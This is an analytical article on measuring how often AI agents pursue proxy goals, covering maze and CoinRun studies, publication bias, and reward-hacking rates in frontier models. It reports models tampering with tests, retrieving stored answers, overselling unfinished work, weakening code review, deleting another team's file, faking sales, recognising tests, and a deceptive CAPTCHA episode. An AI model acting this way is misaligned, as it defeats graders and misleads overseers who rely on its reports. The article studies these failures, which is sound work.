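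The dialogues also show that marking only final answers can mislead researchers. After asking "What's 6?" and hearing that it was 6, Gopher correctly gave 6 + 2 as 8. In another dialogue, it had to evaluate 6 + u, asked for u, learned that u was −4, and answered −4 instead of 2. The first dialogue would count as a success and the second as a failure, although Gopher asked a needless question in the first and its only mistake in the second was the arithmetic. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how likely Gopher was to ask a question or give an answer at each turn. They used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

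### A network that went to the cheese or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of a mixed case. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. They ran it in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square, which they called the decision square.

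The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In most of the others it went towards the corner, though in some it reached neither. So a network that researchers study as an example of goal misgeneralization still pursued the intended goal more often than not.

Mini and colleagues tested 11 measurements of each maze to find out what decided the network's choice. Three had an effect in the same direction however the researchers divided the data:

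- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The longer each distance was, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese. Together, the three distances predicted its choice correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent, so using the distances eliminated nearly two-fifths of the errors made by that guess.

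The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the behavior of an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on its distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, but they are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Subtracting one pattern of activity made the network less likely to seek the cheese, adding another made it more likely to seek the corner, and doing both at once produced both effects. These results fit a network with two partly separate tendencies better than one with a single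 goal that it pursued unreliably.

This network is therefore more accurately described as going to the cheese if the cheese is close, and otherwise to the corner. "It goes to the corner" would be a poor description, and "It goes to the cheese" would be wrong in more than a quarter of the mazes. An agent's reward-seeking could similarly depend on context.

### Two formal tests

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that an agent meets if its reward is low and its paths are more probable for a goal-directed agent than for a device.

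The researchers' results in a small grid make it clear what each condition contributes. They report the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a smaller number means a more probable path:

| Path | As a goal-directed agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
| To the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Wandering until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 |

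The difference of 15.9 in the first row means the path is about 8 million times more probable for an agent than for a device. But the path to the correct position meets the first condition just as easily. That condition separates competent from incompetent behaviour, and only the reward distinguishes a wrong goal from the right one. For the network that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, most paths would look goal-directed, so the verdict would depend on whether its average reward counted as low.

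The same framework can also give a less crude answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent is pursuing a goal R, given its path τ, is

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

In principle, researchers could calculate this for every maze and find that the cheese was the more likely goal in some and the corner in others. But they would first need a prior over possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues say a useful prior is generally hard to define.

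Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. They provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a small amount of extra training.

The two tests can classify the same agent differently. In the original maze with a yellow gem and a red line, the line sometimes disappeared when the program shrank the image. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines. If it walked straight to the gem when the line had disappeared, its behaviour would be goal-directed but earn no reward, so it would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would be a capability failure, because quick tuning could not enable the agent to locate a line missing from its image.

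The definition by Shah and colleagues also requires the agent's behaviour to be consistent with some other goal, which means performing the corresponding task well. The Monster Gridworld agents trained on short episodes didn't collect as many shields as they could have. Shah and colleagues describe the agents' goal as collecting apples and shields. That fits, but if any blend of goals is acceptable, almost any competent behaviour will be consistent with some blend. For their own examples, they wanted a non-trivial task on which the agent's score was near-optimal, but they didn't specify how near.

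### How low is low

Neither test specifies how low the reward has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Shah and colleagues do not formally specify a reference value, although they plot a random agent's score for comparison in two of their experiments.

The paper proposes a scale with two reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is how well they go if events have nothing to do with what people want, as if the benefits of past human work had disappeared. For a number η between 0 and 1, the agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

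V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

The paper's example is a small grid in which people have already moved things close to where they want them. In this grid, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent would have to score 3.9 or less to be 0.5-catastrophic.

This scale helps measure how much harm an agent does, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin but sometimes runs into it does better than no agent, because it collects some coins. The agent that followed a misleading partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order kept incurring penalties and did worse than if it had stayed still. Both agents pursued a proxy, but a threshold at the baseline value would count only the second as pursuing one.

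### What an agent scores by accident

An agent that can't see the coin in CoinRun still hits it sometimes, so researchers need to know how often this happens before they can interpret an agent's score. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when every training level had the coin at the end. On its own, this suggests that the agent was slightly attracted to coins.

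The agents that Shah and colleagues trained with the coin at the end showed no attraction to the coin, since they scored almost the same when it was hidden.

The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, 3.63 percentage points more than their program that always moves right. With 50,000 test levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so luck in the choice of levels can't explain it. But Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the whole difference, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins.

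Hiding the coin is the better comparison. The agent is equally good at avoiding monsters either way, so any difference in its score must come from seeing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues' program is a less skilful player than the agent, so a difference between the two scores could come from either skill or pursuit of the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used another baseline, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

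A simple correction puts an agent's score on a scale from accidental success to the best possible result:

corrected score = (x − b) / (m − b)

Here x is the agent's success rate, b is the rate for an agent that ignores the intended goal, and m is the rate for a skilled agent that pursues it. The affinity measure in Tree Gridworld has the same form. With Armstrong and colleagues' figures, the standard agent's corrected score is about 8 per cent if m is 100 per cent, and about 15 per cent if even a skilled coin-seeker could get only 80 per cent of coins. If the standard agent got 59 per cent of coins when it couldn't see them, its corrected score would be close to zero whatever the value of m.

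The upper reference point should also be based on evidence. Some of the test mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated were unsolvable, so no agent could have reached the cheese in every maze. They used the scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as a guide to the highest score to expect.

Another approach is to leave out situations where accidental success is likely. Mini and colleagues discarded mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner never split, so the 71.4 per cent doesn't include mazes where the mouse would have found the cheese on its way to the corner.

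### Three scoring rules on the same data

Even with a good baseline, the proxy rate depends on how researchers combine the results. Suppose a company tests five delivery robots on 20 streets each. On every street the labelled door isn't blue, so the robot has to choose between the labelled door and a blue one. The labelled door is close to the robot's starting point on 10 streets and far away on the other 10. The table shows how many deliveries each robot made to the blue door.

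| Robot | Labelled door close (10 streets) | Labelled door far away (10 streets) | Total (20 streets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| All robots | 10 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 47 of 100 |

The first rule labels each robot by what it did on most of its streets. Only robot E went to the blue door more than half the time, so the proxy rate is 1 in 5, or 20 per cent.

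The second rule uses the fraction of distinguishing situations in which the robots followed the proxy. That fraction is 47 per cent.

The third rule gives a separate rate for each context. The robots went to the blue door 20 per cent of the time when the labelled door was close and 74 per cent when it was far away.

The company could instead have tested the same robots on streets where the labelled door was far away three-quarters of the time. If they behaved as before in each context, robots B, C and D would go to the blue door on most of their streets, and the majority-label rate would rise from 20 to 80 per cent. The fraction would rise from 47 to about 60 per cent. The separate rates for the two contexts would stay at 20 and 74 per cent.

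Majority labels are the most sensitive to this change because three robots are close to the dividing line. These labels also hide the fact that robots B, C and D behave very differently from A. If all the robots were like A or E, the majority label and the overall fraction would be almost the same, and a two-way label would do little harm.

Separate rates are also the most useful to someone who wants to predict what the robots will do elsewhere. In a town where only 1 delivery in 10 is to a distant door, the expected share of conflicts that end at the blue door is

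0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 74% = 25.4%

Neither the majority labels nor the 47 per cent would be enough to work this out. Someone estimating a base rate can still combine the separate rates into one number if they state how much weight each context gets.

The table assumes that every delivery goes to one of two doors, but some tests allow a compromise. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026), a language model serves two clients whose goals conflict. One client might want money to stay easily available while the other wants growth. For each client, the model chooses between an option that suits that client, one that suits the other, and a mixture. The scenario assigns these goals to the clients rather than training them into the model, but the scoring problem is the same. The paper reports how often the model chose each option and counts a mixture as a deviation from the current client's goal.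 If a model chose the current client's option 60 per cent of the time, a mixture 30 per cent and the other client's option 10 per cent, its deviation rate would be 40 per cent, but only 10 per cent of its choices would favour the other client.

To report separate rates, researchers must choose the contexts, and they may not know in advance which ones matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied one feature, testing agents in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, and mapped the average score for each position. The agents succeeded at a larger share of positions when more training levels separated the two goals, or when the training method was more advanced. A single average would not have shown where in the maze an agent still failed.

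With many contexts and few tests in each, however, some differences will appear by chance, and researchers who search for contexts after seeing the results are likely to find these chance differences. Mini and colleagues started with 11 measurements and kept three, so they could easily have found patterns that existed only in their sample. They checked by repeating the analysis on another 10,000 randomly generated mazes, and their conclusions held.

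## How publication selects the known cases

Even if researchers agreed on what to count and how to score it, they could only calculate a rate from the cases they know about. They know about those cases because somebody built an experiment or noticed something odd, and then decided to publish what they found. Each step can favour one outcome over the other.

### Cases built to show a proxy

Many of the best-known proxy goals come from experiments designed to produce them. Of the five main examples in their paper, Shah and colleagues designed three: the agent that collected too many shields, the agent that cut down its forest, and the language model that asked "What's 6?". Such examples can show how the failure happens but, as the researchers acknowledge, they provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

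They describe the other two examples, a partner-following agent and InstructGPT, as found "in the wild", meaning that nobody had arranged the training to produce a proxy.

Some cases fall in between. Langosco and colleagues chose CoinRun and designed the test, but they didn't have to alter the training levels to make the coin's position a possible proxy, because the game puts the coin at the right-hand end by default.

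Designed and accidental cases can look alike in a list. One image classifier that Shah and colleagues discuss told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because its makers had deliberately used only photographs of wolves in snow. The skin-lesion classifier's response to rulers was unplanned. The ruler case is better evidence about ordinary training, since it shows that a misleading correlation can turn up in data collected for another purpose. But it isn't a random sample of ordinary training, because it became known only because somebody noticed the rulers.

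### The agent that followed its partner

The clearest accidental case comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper on imitation. The researchers wanted an agent that could learn a task by watching somebody else do it and remember what it had seen.

The simulated world had bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. The agent earned 1 point for entering the next sphere in a hidden cyclic order and lost 1 point for entering a wrong one. The order changed from task to task, and either direction around the cycle counted as correct. With five spheres, an agent that picked an order at random would be right 1 time in 12. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order often went round the spheres, then disappeared partway through. The agent earned nothing for following the expert,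 but its training included a separate exercise in predicting where the expert was.

The agent learned to imitate the expert very closely. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. It could also follow an expert whose movements were half random, though it had encountered no such expert in training.

The researchers then had the expert switch to a wrong order partway through an episode, and the agent kept following. In another test, the expert showed a wrong order and left, and the agent kept repeating it alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this "objective misgeneralisation" and find it unsurprising, since the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggest training with a wider range of partners, including some with different objectives, so the agent learns whom to copy.

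Edward Hughes, a member of that team, told Shah and colleagues about the case. They then tested the agent with a partner that always chose a wrong order, and the agent kept following the partner despite the penalties.

There are two reasons for caution in counting this agent as one that pursued a proxy. First, it couldn't solve the task in an episode with no partner, so it isn't clear that it could have worked out the right order alone. Shah and colleagues require that an agent be capable of the intended goal, but the capabilities they list for this one are moving around the world and imitating. Still, the agent would have avoided most of the penalties if it had just stopped following its partner. Second, the designers wanted an agent that copies demonstrations, and this one does. It counts as pursuing a proxy only if the intended goal is the one they rewarded, visiting the spheres in the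 right order.

The case also reached the literature by luck. The original paper presents the agent as a success and mentions the problem under its limitations. Few people would know of it as a proxy goal if Hughes had not recognised it as one and told colleagues who were collecting such examples.

### InstructGPT's harmful answer

InstructGPT is a weaker case. The evidence is a single answer to a question about stealing from a grocery store, and OpenAI had already published that answer. GPT-3, the model OpenAI built InstructGPT from, replied to the same question with a list of other questions instead of advice.

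Shah and colleagues had two explanations for the model's harmful answers. The model may have carried over a habit of being informative from innocent questions, or raters may have rewarded harmful answers because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. One of the model's developers guessed instead that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others marking it down.

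If the ratings had roughly cancelled out, training would have taught the model little about harmful questions, and it might have applied what it learned from innocent ones. That would resemble goal misgeneralization, but the reward would still not have been correct. Shah and colleagues label the case a "possible example" and say its status is still unclear. Their paper therefore contains one fairly clear accidental case and one doubtful one.

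Accidental cases are more informative when the people who found them also report how many tests they ran. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. But this figure is public because something went wrong, and uneventful tests seldom get their own report.

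### How selection changes a rate

A simple model shows how far selection can move a published rate. Let p be the true share of agents that pursue a proxy. Let s₁ be the probability that researchers publish a case in which the agent learned a proxy, and s₀ the probability that they publish one in which it learned the intended goal. The share of proxies among published cases is then

p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀)

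In an invented example, p = 0.1, s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 0.02. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 pursue a proxy, and researchers publish 50 of those cases. The other 900 pursue the intended goal, and researchers publish 18 of those. Proxies therefore make up 50 of the 68 published cases, or about 74 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the agents pursue one.

Only the ratio of s₁ to s₀ matters, as the same formula in odds makes clear:

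published odds = true odds × (s₁ / s₀)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 25. A reader who knew the ratio could divide the published odds by it to recover the true rate. The next table gives the true rate for the same published share of 74 per cent under several other invented ratios.

| How much likelier researchers are to publish a proxy (s₁/s₀) | True proxy rate |
|---|---|
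| Half as likely | 85% |
| Equally likely | 74% |
| 5 times as likely | 36% |
| 25 times as likely | 10% |
| 100 times as likely | 3% |

Collecting more cases doesn't help if researchers keep selecting them the same way. With 6,800 cases instead of 68, the published share would still be about 74 per cent, and a reader might trust it more.

When a collection accepts only failures, s₀ is zero and the published share is 100 per cent whatever the true rate. Shah and colleagues, for example, keep a public spreadsheet of goal misgeneralization and invite researchers to submit examples. This is a sensible way to study the failure, but it gives researchers no reason to submit an agent that learned the right goal.

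### Which results researchers publish

Nobody seems to have measured s₁ and s₀ for proxy goals, but there is evidence of selective publication in other fields. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, cites work by Fanelli that found rising rates of positive results across disciplines, and work by Franco and colleagues that linked selective reporting to unpublished null results. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Reviewers may reject them, few people cite them, and writing them up takes time away from other work.

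Which results count as negative depends on who is publishing. A team that wants to demonstrate goal misgeneralization is disappointed when the agent goes for the coin. A team announcing a capable new agent is disappointed when it pursues a proxy, and will give that result at most a paragraph on limitations, as Bhoopchand and colleagues did. The ratio s₁/s₀ may therefore be well above 1 in papers about alignment and below 1 in the much larger literature on building agents. A survey would tend to overstate the rate of proxy pursuit if it drew only on alignment papers, and to understate it if it drew only on papers about building agents.

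Papers about proxies also report some successes, mostly as comparisons, such as the CoinRun agents that learned to seek coins after varied training. But the number of successes depends on how many comparisons the researchers chose to include, so counting them wouldn't give a rate either.

Independent checks could catch some errors in the published cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8 per cent. Navaie coded all ten alone, and the measure probably misses checks made after a paper was published, since the paper could not have cited them. Among the game experiments, a later replication supported the CoinRun result. Ramanauskas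 and Şimşek found a flaw in the original yellow-gem test.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

The selection formula assumes that authors have interpreted their published cases correctly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) doubt this for related research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that people don't want them to have.

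The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers noted the most impressive signs, such as "water bird" from a chimp that had seen a swan, and didn't ask how often an apt combination would turn up by chance. Then Herb Terrace set out to record every exchange between a chimp called Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published this result.

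One modern example from Summerfield and colleagues is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI hasn't released the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much other help the model had.

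Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a suitable control condition. For example, researchers may tell a model to finish a set of problems and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, they may report that it resists being turned off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would be weak evidence that it wants to keep running.

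The game experiments on proxy goals mostly avoid the weakness that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Shah and colleagues hid the coin to see whether their CoinRun agents were using it, and compared the shield-collecting agents with others trained on longer episodes. Their InstructGPT example does have this weakness, because it is a single exchange with no count of how the model answered similar questions.

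Summerfield and colleagues also say that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers on scheming, and that people who sincerely worry about dangerous AI may over-interpret signs of it. This is a reason to expect a high s₁/s₀ in that field, but they don't measure how many null results went unpublished.

They expect some readers to object that anecdotes are good enough for anyone concerned with the worst case. They agree that an anecdote can draw attention to a risk, but say that only replication can distinguish a lasting tendency from a one-off response to unusual circumstances. They also expect the objection that AI changes too fast for slow, careful experiments. They admit that the comparison with apes doesn't hold here and that researchers should sometimes publish early, but they think the field favours speed too much. Even if anecdotes are enough for safety planning, estimating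 a base rate requires the dull results as well.

### Proxies that nobody detects

The known cases seem likely to overstate how often agents pursue a proxy, at least in research on alignment. But an agent can also pursue a proxy without anyone noticing. If Bhoopchand and colleagues had tested their agent only with experts that knew the right order, it would have scored very well.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all agents pursue a proxy but only 1 in 20 of those undergoes a test that reveals it. Even if researchers published every result, the apparent rate would be 2.5 per cent.

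Undetected proxies and selective publication can partly offset each other. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 agents pursue a proxy and tests reveal 250 of them. If researchers publish half of those, 125 proxy cases appear in print. The other 9,750 agents all look successful, and if researchers publish 2 per cent of them, that adds 195 apparent successes. Proxy cases then make up 125 of the 320 published cases, or 39 per cent. This is below the true 50 per cent, although researchers were 25 times likelier to publish a detected proxy than an apparent success. Without some idea of how many proxies go undetected, we can't be sure whether the published record overstates or understates the true rate.

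People can miss a case even when they are looking for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins to outside systems found three but overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts a month later, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in.

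In its later, wider search, Anthropic scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins remained undiscovered in those transcripts. It provides little evidence about proxy goals in general, because an agent can pursue one without accessing the internet.

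Proxy goals may also be getting harder to detect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A proxy goal could also go undetected if an agent behaved as its designers intended whenever it recognised a test.

### Cases that companies withhold

Companies hold most of the evidence about the most capable agents, and outsiders usually see it on terms the companies have agreed to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out such terms in unusual detail. METR wanted to judge whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models.

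The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. A company could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed this, so readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out.

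METR, which depends on good relations with the companies, also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and because it disclosed these choices, readers can take them into account. But a claim that matters little for assessing the risk of agents operating outside human control could still matter to someone counting how often agents pursue proxy goals.

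Anthropic's power to restrict what reviewers publish differs between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

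A company's right to veto what evaluators publish can bias the record even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may soften their claims in advance. But a company may also withhold a transcript for reasons other than embarrassment, such as protecting a customer or keeping a security flaw secret. So we can't assume that the withheld material is mostly unfavorable, or use the redactions to estimate how many cases of agents pursuing a proxy it contains.

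### What registered studies would change

Other sciences have dealt with selective publication through registered reports. Researchers commit to a question and methods before they know the results, and a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the study finds. Both kinds of outcome then have the same chance of being published, so s₁ and s₀ are equal and cancel in the formula, and the published share is an unbiased estimate of p for the set-ups in those studies.

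Preregistration is a weaker safeguard because researchers file their plan in public but may still not publish a disappointing result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. A registry would at least show that the other two existed. Suppose researchers register 40 set-ups and report on 25, and the agent pursued a proxy in 10 of those. The rate across all 40 must then be between 25 per cent, if none of the missing 15 produced a proxy-seeking agent, and 62.5 per cent, if all of them did.

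Publishing more null results would also help. In the first invented example, researchers published 2 per cent of the cases in which the agent learned the intended goal. If they published 25 per cent instead, the share of published cases in which the agent learned a proxy would fall from 74 to about 18 per cent, much closer to the true share of 10 per cent.

Registering a study would not reveal a proxy that its tests couldn't detect. The plan would have to name in advance the situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy. It would also have to say how the researchers chose the set-ups, because results from games picked to display the problem would not show how often it occurs in other games. Registration would also take time and money, which is a small burden for a maze agent that trains in 40 minutes but a large one for a frontier model that its developer may replace within months.

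For such models, a company could file its planned tests with an outside evaluator and later report how many it ran and how many found the model pursuing a proxy. Navaie proposes several levels of disclosure to protect commercial secrets and dangerous details. These two totals would reveal very little of either.

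## How often frontier reasoning models exploit their graders

Since 2025, evaluators have published reward-hacking rates for the most capable language models, usually from a known number of runs. These rates alone don't show whether a model that exploits its grader has a proxy goal, and using them as evidence requires knowing what the evaluators counted.

Most of the models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The grader is often a set of tests that the model's code must pass. A model that can run commands may be able to change the tests, find stored answers, or write code that works only on the likely test cases.

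The US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This definition is sensible for checking whether a test score is meaningful, but some of the exploits it counts may be misunderstandings.

### Measured rates

Some of the figures come from capability tests in which evaluators noticed cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) is mainly about OpenAI's o3. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a minimum rate of cheating on tasks that take people many hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* puts that minimum at 16 per cent. Rogero describes a similar review by Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

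Other researchers set out to measure exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computing tasks. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, has tested 20 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including some released in November 2026. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead examines sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work.

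| Source | Date | Models and tasks | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | June 2025 | Early version of o3, HCAST software tasks | All runs | 0.7% |
| METR | June 2025 | o3, one research task, five versions of the prompt | 20 runs per prompt | 70% to 95% |
| Thaman | May 2026 | 13 models, multi-step tasks with tools | All attempts | 0% to 13.9% |
| METR | Mid-2026 | Several companies' agents, long tasks | Apparently successful runs | At least 16% |
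| Cursor, in Rogero | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | Successful solutions | 63% |
| Transluce | August 2026 | Coding agents in real use | Sessions | About 2% for each of two severe behaviours |
| Gray Swan | December 2026 | 20 models, 25 scenarios | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

### Cheating on tests of ability

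METR's two figures for o3 differ because the tasks differ. HCAST is a broad collection of software tasks, while RE-Bench is a smaller set of research engineering tasks. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and drew the model's attention to the possibility. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

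An overall rate for o3 would therefore depend mostly on the mix of tasks. It would be about 4 per cent if 1 run in 10 came from RE-Bench, and about 15 per cent if half did.

METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who hacked the way the models did. People could cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did.

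The 16 per cent figure from 2026 has a different denominator, since METR divided by apparently successful runs. Suppose an agent tries to cheat in a share c of its runs. If cheating produces an apparent success with probability a, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability b, then cheating accounts for this share of the successes:

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

Suppose an agent tries to cheat on 10 per cent of its attempts, on easy and hard tasks alike, and 80 per cent of those attempts succeed. On easy tasks, where honest attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of successes involve cheating. On hard tasks, where honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, 31 per cent do. A high rate of cheating among successes on long tasks is therefore a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that long tasks make agents more inclined to cheat.

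Cursor's figure is also a share of successful runs only. An auditor model reviewed 731 runs and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This counts as a hack because the evaluators wanted to measure problem-solving, though a programmer might be praised for looking up an existing fix at work.

Rogero also cites a METR figure that includes failed hacking attempts. On an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80 per cent of the time.

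### Benchmarks built to measure exploits

Thaman's tasks, such as searching logs or building a small machine-learning pipeline, can all be solved honestly, but each also has a shortcut. An agent might find a file containing the answers, or notice that the checker never examines one of the outputs. The instructions don't mention honesty or monitoring. A program classifies each run from its logs, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

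Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, in which later tasks depended on earlier results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits. If we treat the separate tasks and chains as 75 independent trials, zero exploits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 0.6 per cent, less than 1 in 75, so Thaman probably counted the tasks within a chain separately.

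ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks whose tests a model can pass only by cheating. A model's score is therefore its cheating rate, and nobody has to judge its intentions. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

The two benchmarks measure behaviour in different circumstances, and real work includes both. If 2 per cent of an agent's tasks are impossible, and it cheats on 60 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest, it cheats on about 2.2 per cent of all tasks. More than half of that cheating occurs on the impossible tasks. Either rate alone would therefore give a poor estimate of the total.

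*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve work other than coding. In one, a customer service agent must give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers check whether it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every frontier model tested exploited the grader at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

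The customer service rate is a difference between two rates, with negative values set to zero. If a model withholds the link at random, equally often from both kinds of customer, the difference will sometimes be positive by chance, and the negative differences that would have cancelled this out are counted as zero. The same is true of the setting in which an email assistant might hide a message recommending its replacement. Small positive rates in these two settings are therefore weak evidence of an exploit.

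Both of these May 2026 studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so Gray Swan's results are a better guide to the newest ones. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Each model therefore had perhaps a few hundred runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent rate probably reflects cheating in only one or two of them.

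Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious mistake or overreach, but the agent didn't exploit a grader.

### Real coding sessions

Transluce studied 8,600 sessions, some from its own staff's use of coding agents and the rest from a public collection. It looked for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done or concealing errors. It also looked for agents that evaded monitoring by weakening a review process without permission, for example by adding their code to the main version of a project. Each behaviour was severe in about 2 per cent of sessions.

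These sessions were not tests, so the results avoid the problem of models behaving differently when they suspect they are being tested. But an ordinary session often has no automatic grader to exploit. The closest equivalent is a user who reads the agent's summary and decides whether to accept the work. Overselling could get inadequate work past that user, as an exploit gets it past a grader. Two per cent of all sessions could also be a much larger share of the sessions in which the agent got stuck and had something to hide.

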